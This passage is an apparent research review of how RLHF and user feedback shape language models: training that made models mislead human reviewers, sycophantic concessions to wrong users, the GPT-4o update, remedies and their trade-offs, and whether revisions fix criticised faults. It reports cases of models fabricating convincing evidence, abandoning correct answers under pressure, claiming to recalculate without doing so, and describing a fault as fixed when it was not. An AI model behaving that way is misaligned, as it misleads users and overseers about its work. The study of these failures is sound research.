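Wen and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct. They call this the false-positive rate, though accepting a flawed answer is a miss in the terms used above. To make the comparison fair, they counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

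| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Reviewers approved more answers from the trained models, but the models were hardly more accurate. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra approvals, since reviewers used the full three minutes for the reading questions in both conditions. For the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

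The trained reading model still made up evidence, but the evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet the reviewer's own tests found errors only in the earlier program.

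### Bugs in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and found serious problems in its code. They had planned to build on the work, but became suspicious when the reading models they trained chose the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of cases.

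The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model in training, but not the passage. It therefore couldn't check the argument against the text and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training received only a small part of each passage, because the code cut the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the answer. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, so in most cases the model could only guess an answer and argue for it.

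Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for the reading task with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage. This required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and they also told it to reason before answering. They report in their main text that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, though their appendix gives 36% to 70%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing between the two options.

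Another run complicates their explanation. They kept the newer model and the new instructions but hid the passage from the reward model again and restored the cuts. In the original experiment, the sign of trouble was that accuracy fell while the reward rose. This time accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the whole cause, and the original result is at least fragile. The choice of model or the wording of the instructions must also have mattered, but they didn't have the computing time to find out which.

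The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its effect. They also did not rerun the task-specific version of the reading experiment or any of the human judgements.

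Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design. They hid the passage to imitate a real reviewer, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They pointed out that they had never instructed, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They also said that cutting long texts is common in popular training software and among companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

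The reply's case that nobody set out to build a deceptive model is fair, but its claim that the procedure was standard is less convincing. A hurried reviewer reads part of an article and can look up a doubtful quotation, but this reward model had no text at all. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper didn't mention the missing passages or the cuts, so readers couldn't judge how realistic the setup was.

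The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to see, and its figures can't be used to estimate the size of any such effect in current chat models. The programming result is more reliable than the reading results, but no one has repeated it with the problems fixed. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products that companies optimised on user feedback, the kind of signal OpenAI linked to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

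People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever went wrong in the training, so two equally wrong answers can differ greatly in how easily a reviewer catches them. Even before the disputed training, reviewers with relevant skills and money at stake accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. Those figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which may have been harder than usual to judge, and the reviewers were working under time pressure.

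## How training on human feedback shapes a model's response to criticism

A model that receives criticism can change its plan, defend it, or recheck the disputed step before doing either. Its training largely determines which it does. Researchers still dispute whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to see. The effect of RLHF on how models answer objections is easier to study, because a researcher can write the objection and record whether the model concedes.

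### Comparisons and the reward model

In RLHF, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The prompt can be a whole conversation, so some comparisons start with a plan and a user's objection to it. The model might apologise and change the plan in one answer, and explain why the plan should stay as it is in the other.

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. The usual way to turn two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

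P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, while a gap of 1 means that 73% of raters should prefer A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. With enough comparisons, the gap settles near the log-odds of the choice, where p is the share of raters who prefer A:

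r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The scores reflect what raters chose, whatever their reasons. Picking an answer raises its score in the same way whether the rater picked it because it is true or because it agrees with the user.

### Maximising the reward

Developers then train the chat model to write answers with high scores. If they maximised the score alone, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chat model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x, training tries to maximise

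E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. E is the average over answers from the model in training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalized, so a small β lets training move the model far from the reference model to increase reward.

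The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity above equals β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the quantity is largest when π equals π*.

In other words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes a model agree more with mistaken users. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Real training only approximates the formula, because developers have a limited number of comparisons and stop before reaching the optimum.

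### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose that when a user criticises an answer, raters prefer a reply that concedes over one that stands firm 62% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also that the reference model concedes in 30% of cases, that all conceding replies get the same score, and that all firm ones do too. If we apply the formula for π* to both kinds of reply and divide one by the other, Z(x) cancels:

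new odds of conceding = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The old odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives new odds of about 3.2. The trained model therefore concedes in about 76% of cases, although raters only mildly preferred it. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of cases in which the trained model concedes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
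| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Training makes whichever reply raters favour more common, so if 62% of raters had preferred the firm reply instead, the same training with β = 0.25 would have cut the share from 30% to about 5%.

The result also depends on how often the reference model concedes. One that concedes in only 1% of cases would concede in about 7% after training. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is small whenever the reference model assigns nearly all its probability to one reply, so good knowledge of a subject gives some protection against the shift.

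### What the model learns

A model trained with such a reward learns to treat a complaint as a request for a change, and to apologise and comply. This is often the right response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classify about half of users' feedback as expressing personal preferences, and the user is the authority on those. When the woman with the heater says that her mornings are cold, the model should not argue. Complying also helps when she points out a real mistake.

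Conceding to criticism does harm when the user is wrong. Suppose the model had kept to its first plan, to run one appliance at a time, and the user had replied that her brother fitted a 30-ampere fuse years ago without any trouble. If the model conceded, it would recommend the dangerous fuse. A rater who knew nothing about wiring might well prefer that reply, since it is friendly and solves her problem.

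Conceding to critics helps only if they are usually right. If users object to 100 steps and are right about 70 of them, a model that always concedes may repair those 70 but spoils 30 good ones. Lay users are probably right less often on matters such as wire capacity, where a wrong concession is also most dangerous.

The training formulas allow a model to treat right and wrong objections differently, because the reward model scores each reply based on the whole conversation. The reward model can favour conceding to a right objection and rejecting a wrong one, but it learns to do so only if raters tell the two apart often enough.

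### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions where the user held a mistaken belief. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an answer.

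For most prompts, the reward model gave truthful replies higher scores. To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, the researchers drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the chosen reply more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely on the rest. A model also endorsed mistakes more often overall after RLHF than before it. Commercial laboratories' reward models may differ from the public ones used in this test.

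The theory also explains how a reward model can favour corrections even if raters usually prefer agreement. The gap between the two rewards depends on the average log-odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If agreement wins nine comparisons by 55% to 45% but loses a tenth by 95% to 5%, the average log-odds for agreement are about −0.11, which slightly favours the correction. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices. Raters who firmly reject glaring errors can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement, but only if they notice the errors.

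Raters may like agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person is likely to believe any misconception in it. They have not tested this, but it would matter for companies that train on users' ratings.

### "Are you sure?"

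Sycophancy became a regular research subject in 2022 and 2023. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and traced it partly to raters who rewarded agreement. In their data, replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win a comparison, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. In their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that models performed worse after a user questioned their answers without giving a reason.

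*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat models in this line of work dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. These models are several generations old, and the range is too wide to say much about any particular model.

### Current models under pressure

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers replayed short conversations in which the model had already judged whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without offering another. In a control version, the researchers deleted the user's remark but still asked the model for its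 verdict again. They measured the effect of a remark as the increase in changed verdicts over the control.

The table gives this increase in percentage points for four of the models:

| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

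Across ten models, a model's rank for steadiness under mild questioning barely predicted its rank when a user stated a view. A company that tested GPT-5 mini only with mild questioning would conclude that it was steady, yet the model often gives way to a user who states a view. The same model can therefore respond very differently to "are you sure about the fuse?" and "I think a 30-ampere fuse is fine" when a user critiques its plan.

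An opposing opinion moved models' verdicts far more on questions that were hard for them. The researchers had asked each question 21 times beforehand to see how consistent a model's verdicts were. The opinion's effect was about 40 percentage points larger where those verdicts were clearly split than where they were unanimous. But questions with unanimous verdicts, which were the majority, still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

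Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. That may reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The test can't show which, because the researchers did not treat any verdict on these questions as the correct one.

A user may also bring an argument, perhaps copied from a website or another chatbot. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. After a correct answer, they showed the model an AI-written argument for a wrong option, without any sign that a user disagreed. Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest model, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%.

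Larger models within the Qwen family changed their answers less often, but size didn't explain the differences between families. Longer arguments were not consistently more effective. All seven models changed their answers more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average. A plausible but wrong argument can therefore lead a model to abandon a correct answer even when it isn't deferring to another person.

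Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Huang and Zhang switched off or minimised reasoning for nine of their eleven models. Models may behave differently with reasoning on.

### When the criticism is right

Changing an answer is a failure only if the original was right, so Huang and Zhang ran a second test with known answers. Six models had to track two counters through a series of steps and say whether one had passed a threshold. In this test, a user who stated the opposite view was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

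Like a good adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view and 65 when the user mildly questioned the answer. It did this by redoing the calculation. Its replies contained visible calculations 15% of the time in the control version and 70% to 91% of the time under four of the six civil remarks. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies ended on the correct side.

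Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in to users' disagreement almost everywhere, usually without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. In one conversation, it reached a correct answer in 54 steps, but after the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. A reader could easily mistake that reply for a careful correction.

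Written reasoning can also make a model resist criticism it should accept. The researchers replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with full step-by-step derivations. When the derivation was correct, users' objections caused few additional changes. But a derivation with one deliberate error also made the model more likely to keep its wrong conclusion when the user questioned the answer. The model still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies under one challenge and 38% under another, compared with 6% and 4% in which it abandoned the correct one. When the researchers repeated the test on new problems, it was not clear that a correct derivation made the model less likely to change its answer.

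Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately whether four small open models accept valid corrections and whether they give in to unsupported ones. They paired each question with real evidence for the correct answer. After a wrong answer, the models switched to the correct one in 54–64% of cases on average when the evidence came as a neutral reference note, but in 40–56% when the user presented the same evidence as her own view. The same models abandoned 17–74% of their correct answers when the user merely suggested a wrong one and asked if they were sure.

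For three of the four models, unsupported pressure overturned correct answers more often than a user's genuine evidence corrected wrong ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions a model got wrong were probably harder for it. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found the same imbalance when the pressure came from other AI models. Harmful changes increased much more when those models unanimously gave a wrong answer than helpful changes did when they unanimously gave a correct one.

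### Where the habit begins

If RLHF alone caused models to give in to criticism, they would do so only after RLHF. Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of small open models from different points in training. They asked multiple-choice questions and replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that gave usable results mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model. The released versions dropped the correct answer more than half the time when they had only slightly preferred it.

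The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so a model can pick it up by imitating example conversations. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest at that point and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

Further training also made the models more confident in their answers. A more confident model is less likely to accept a wrong suggestion in the original question, but it is also less likely to abandon its own mistakes. Confidence gave surprisingly little protection against wrong suggestions made later in the conversation. When the user named a specific wrong alternative, the trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, and some switched nearly as often from answers they had strongly preferred.

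Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 versions from 30 training histories and found that models usually gave way to users already before any post-training. In OLMo 3, the tendency rose sharply when developers added example instructions to the later part of pre-training. Between a base model and its released version, the tendency typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points.

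This partly conflicts with Yao and colleagues' result, and the methods may explain some of the difference. Huang and Cai used moral questions and wrote the model's initial verdict themselves, while Yao and colleagues used factual questions and let the model give its own answer first. A base model may give up a verdict more easily when it didn't choose that verdict itself.

Post-training had a large effect on which questions a model gave in to pressure on. Models that developers had trained differently from the same base gave in on different questions. A buyer who knows that one model resists pressure about medicine can't assume that a related model will too.

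The 62% example therefore describes only one stage of training. The 30% starting rate can come from pre-training or imitation, and preference training then raises or lowers it depending on what raters reward.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies can also train models on user ratings, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

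In an invented example, the main signal scores conceding to a wrong objection 0.4 lower than standing firm, while users' ratings score it 0.6 higher. Trained on the main signal alone with β = 0.25, a model that initially conceded in 30% of cases would concede in about 8%. Trained on the sum of the two signals, which favours conceding by 0.2, it would concede in about 49%.

Users also rate a plan before slow harms can appear, such as wiring that overheats years later. In its first statement, which a user copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

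Before release, OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of evidence, the approval of users in a small trial. Its automated tests also looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users are pleased is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to please them.

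The episode is evidence that a feedback signal can help push a widely used product towards agreeing with its users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't report how often the model was sycophantic before or after it.

### Learning from the plans that users keep

A company can train on users' judgements without collecting ratings. People tend to share or reuse outputs that worked, and those outputs can end up in the next model's training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

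The researchers gave the model 1,000 tasks in each of three standard planning puzzles: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes through a warehouse. A program took the place of the users and kept only the plans that worked. If the model had solved a task more than once, the researchers kept the shortest plan. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept plans and the reasoning that led to them, and repeated the cycle five times.

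The number of solved tasks rose by 196% in the block and box puzzles and by 401% in the rover puzzle. Later versions also found longer plans than the original model had, so they had learned more than how to format an answer. Much of the improvement came from training only on good plans. In the block puzzle, the original model solved 52 tasks on average, and the fifth version solved 154. When the researchers trained on every plan, good or bad, the fifth version solved only 79, even though it had 4,017 training examples instead of 356.

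Corrêa and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a model only on the plans people keep is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a standard method, each attempt changes the model's weights in proportion to its reward. If kept plans have a reward of 1 and discarded plans have a reward of 0, the discarded plans have no effect, and the update is a multiple of the one from ordinary fine-tuning on the kept plans. People therefore set a reward implicitly when they choose which plans to keep.

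The researchers warn that such an implicit reward is hard to inspect and could work against a model's safety training. This follows from their mathematics, but they did not test it, and their simulated user never accepted a broken plan, as real users do. Of the GPT-4o-mini plans that the hypothetical user in the previous section inspected and accepted, 7.5% were flawed, and training on her choices would count each of those as a success.

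Balepur and colleagues found that people tended to choose shorter plans, so a model that learned from such choices could also gradually drop precautions. For example, a repair plan that leaves out switching off the power is shorter than one that includes it, and will usually seem to work just as well. Keeping the shortest working plan is harmless in a block puzzle, because every step that matters is part of the rules.

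### Remedies and their side effects

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting a fixed amount whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the 62% example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap and leave the model conceding in 30% of cases, as it did before training. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents training from increasing this agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible.

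They didn't test this version, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy. The method also requires knowing during training when the user is wrong. Applying the penalty to every objection would discourage justified concessions too.

Another approach is to train the model on examples of standing firm. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One set of comparisons rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and another rewarded accepting real evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions. A good remedy would lower the rate of giving in to pressure and raise the rate of accepting a user's evidence.

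| Questions | Pressure training: gives in | Pressure training: accepts evidence | Both kinds of training: gives in | Both kinds of training: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | −41.9 | +11.3 | −46.9 | +20.1 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −48.9 | −26.4 | +9.7 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −53.2 | +11.1 | −0.2 |

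Pressure training alone made this model give in less often on all four sets, but also much harder to correct on two of them. Counting only how often it gave in would have missed this. Training on both kinds of example worked better, but it failed on mathematics. Across all four models, resistance to pressure and willingness to accept correction did not both improve in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B, which initially resisted pressure best, gave in more often on all four sets after pressure training.

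The same trade-off appears beyond these small models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a user's wrong answer with how often they adopted helpful new information. It tested leading commercial models and open ones, with and without instructions to avoid sycophancy. It also tested the open models with steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. The two rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90 among the open models. Some remedies may therefore reduce sycophancy mainly by making models less responsive to everything, including helpful information.

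Telling the model to reason step by step or to reflect before revising has not solved the problem either. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, neither instruction reliably reduced harmful changes while preserving helpful ones. Sonnet 4.6 got better results when it recalculated its answers, but those were on problems that a model can solve again from the information in the question.

AI companies have added remedies for sycophancy to their own training. In its first statement on GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would delay a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model.

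*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial examples of users pushing back. In the paper's tests, models from February 2026 resisted misleading challenges better than those from October 2025, but remained vulnerable to later challenges in the sequence. They tended to hold their position if they had a rebuttal and withdraw it otherwise.

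*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found the same limit when it tested six remedies on three sets of questions. The pressure came from scripted answers by other models instead of a user. Every remedy that made a model more resistant to wrong answers also made it less receptive to correct ones. Models conformed most where they had no independent way to check the answer, and the paper recommends supplying such a check instead of another instruction to resist pressure. For the woman with the heater, the check could be the rating of the wire in her wall, which doesn't depend on her preference or the model's politeness.

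## Whether a revision fixes what was criticised

A model can agree with a criticism and still fail to repair the plan. Suppose an electrician tells the woman with the heater that the wires in her wall can't safely carry 30 amperes. She tells the model, which apologises and writes a new version. She can't tell from the apology whether the new version still includes the fuse or has dropped something that was right before.

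She can put the same correct criticism in three ways:

- She can say only that the plan is wrong: "That won't work."
- She can name the problem: "That fuse is too big for the wiring."
- She can give the fix: "Put the 15-ampere fuse back and run one appliance at a time."

Users seldom give the fix, as the LMSYS conversations showed.

### Repairing deliberately damaged answers

In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested all three kinds of feedback on answers with a known fault. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four different ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers:

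- It swapped a cause with its effect.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one.
- It reversed a condition, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was not an administrator.
- It removed a detail that the answer needed to be correct or safe.

For example, a database command for deleting inactive users deletes every user if one detail, the condition that selects inactive users, is missing. The shorter command still runs, and a non-expert would have no reason to suspect it. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

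Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback, in the short, casual style of a chat user. It had planted the faults itself, so its feedback could target them exactly. A large model, again Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised the answers once with the feedback and once with only a general request to improve them. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then used a description of each fault to judge whether the revision had fixed it.

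The table gives the share of faults that each model repaired. The researchers tested the two weaker kinds of feedback on a smaller sample.

| Model | No feedback | "Wrong" only | Names the problem | Gives the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Small | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the small model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix. By either set of figures, the fix raises the repair rate by more than 30 percentage points. For the large model, it cuts the share of unrepaired faults from 13.7% to 4.4%.

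Telling the large model only that it was wrong helped little. When the fault was a swapped cause and effect, the model repaired 79.6% of cases with this feedback and 84.8% with none, though the sample was small enough for the difference to be chance.

Telling the model how to fix a plan didn't guarantee a repair either. When the fault was a missing detail, the large model still failed to restore it in about 5% of cases and the small model in about 21%. These users could probably have spotted the omission easily because they had told the model what to add, but a user who assumed that the model had followed her instruction might not check.

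### Repairing faults that real users reported

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. The large model dealt with the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% after seeing it. For the small model, the rates were 26% and 53%.

The figures for real feedback are less reliable than those for the planted faults. People who checked a sample agreed well with the AI judge on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but only slightly better than chance on the real feedback (0.24). One likely reason is that a real user who writes "that is incorrect" doesn't say what a correct answer would contain, so a judge can tell whether the model changed something in response but not whether the change was right. The researchers treat the figures for real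 feedback as an approximation.

The direction of the result is believable because it matches the controlled test. How often real criticism leads to a real repair remains uncertain.

### Why an AI judge preferred the unrepaired answer

Earlier research had suggested that user feedback barely improves a model's answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the measurement method was at fault. Researchers often show a judge model two answers and ask which is better, without telling it what was wrong with the original. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the large model's revisions this way, it preferred those made without feedback 37.8% of the time, preferred those made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties.

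That could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the fault, so the researchers limited the comparison to pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. For the large model, there were 205 such pairs with planted faults, and the judge picked the repaired answer in 54.6% of them and the unrepaired one in 39.0%.

The judge could recognise the faults when almost nothing else differed, choosing the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many ways besides the fault. Models given no feedback focused more on tone, layout and concision, and the judge seems to have favoured their revisions for this.

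The judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the revision. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same fault itself without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. This is consistent with shared gaps, although some faults may be harder for any model to detect.

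With real feedback, the judge picked the revision that had addressed the complaint in only 34% of the large model's pairs. This is weaker evidence of a bad judge, because the figure depends on the labels that people often disagreed with and the judge couldn't see what the user had asked for.

If a user asks another chatbot which of two versions is better, the chatbot may therefore pick the one that still has the fault. A better question is whether the new version corrects that specific fault, which is what the researchers asked when they measured repairs.

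### Trying again with and without feedback

A second version can be better than the first just because the model had another try. In *Seq@K* (2026), Yen, Yang and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of feedback by comparing two measures. Pass@K is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in K attempts without seeing its earlier attempts or any feedback. Seq@K is the share it solves within K attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and gets feedback after each failure.

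For a single task, the two measures are:

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Seq@K = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

Here p is the chance that a separate attempt succeeds, and p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed and the model has read the feedback. Later terms are defined the same way. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five separate attempts. If feedback raised its chance to 50% on each attempt after the first, the total would be 95%. But if it resubmitted its first answer each time, the total would stay at 20%. A model that keeps too much of its draft can therefore do worse with feedback than it would by starting again each time without feedback.

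The table shows results for four models on 40 programming tasks, with up to five attempts per task. In the middle column, the model learned only that its program had failed hidden tests. In the last column, it also saw up to two of the failed tests, usually with the correct result and its program's result.

| Model | Separate attempts (Pass@5) | Told only that it failed (Seq@5) | Shown failed tests (Seq@5) |
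|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The four models perform similarly when they make separate attempts, but when they are shown failed tests, Sonnet solves more than twice as many tasks as Qwen. Sonnet also improves a lot when told only that its program failed, probably because it can work out the reason by rereading its own code, while Qwen does not improve.

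On other kinds of tasks, that message was nearly useless. Yen and colleagues tested six models on DKR, a set of tasks that require applying specialised knowledge and rules supplied with the task. Telling the models only that they had failed raised their success by an average of one percentage point compared with separate attempts. A model can check its code against the program's definite purpose, but it has no way to narrow down the many reasons a plan or written review can fail.

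A model's gain from extra attempts is also a poor predictor of its gain from feedback. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08 (95% interval −0.47 to 0.31). Someone choosing a model for the critique loop would learn more by testing how it handles criticism than by scoring its first drafts.

### How much of the feedback a revision meets

Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 list each request in the feedback and judge whether the revision met it, ignoring invalid requests. Of 842 revisions, 22% met none of the requests, 34% met at least one fully or partly but not all, and 44% met all of them. A second model labelled a sample of 165 revisions and agreed with Opus 5.5 on 80%. No person labelled the revisions, and three of the models that wrote them were also versions of Claude.

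Some of the 22% contained no revision. In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

Other revisions changed the wrong thing. In one task, the model was instructed to advise on side jobs and decline questions about anything else. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question and received feedback that it should have declined. In each new version, it kept arguing that painting still mattered and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions. It failed the same requirement five times. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and added the refusal in its third attempt.

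A model can also describe a fault correctly without fixing it. A failed test showed Qwen3 Coder Flash that its program used the wrong name for a function. Its fourth attempt described the mismatch as a copying error in the task, but the code still used the old name. A user who can't read code would have only the explanation to rely on, and might conclude that the model had fixed the problem.

These failures are compatible with the evidence that models give in to criticism too easily, because a model can concede in one sentence, but to repair a plan it must find every step that the criticism affects and change each one correctly. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, do not fully use the feedback they receive. The paper ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the material and the complexity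 of the reasoning, but did not find the cause. Different ways of sampling the model's answers helped only modestly.

### Fixing one fault and breaking something else

Many of the revisions that met every request still failed. Yen and colleagues attribute this to regressions, which were more common in tasks with many separate requirements than in programming.

In one DKR task, a model had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. For example, it had to flag damaging generalisations about groups, and it had to pass passages that raised serious ethical concerns on to someone else rather than rewrite them. GPT-5.2's fourth attempt failed only the requirement on generalisations. The fifth attempt fixed that but proposed rewrites of passages it should have passed on, so it failed a requirement that the fourth had met. None of its versions met all 18 requirements.

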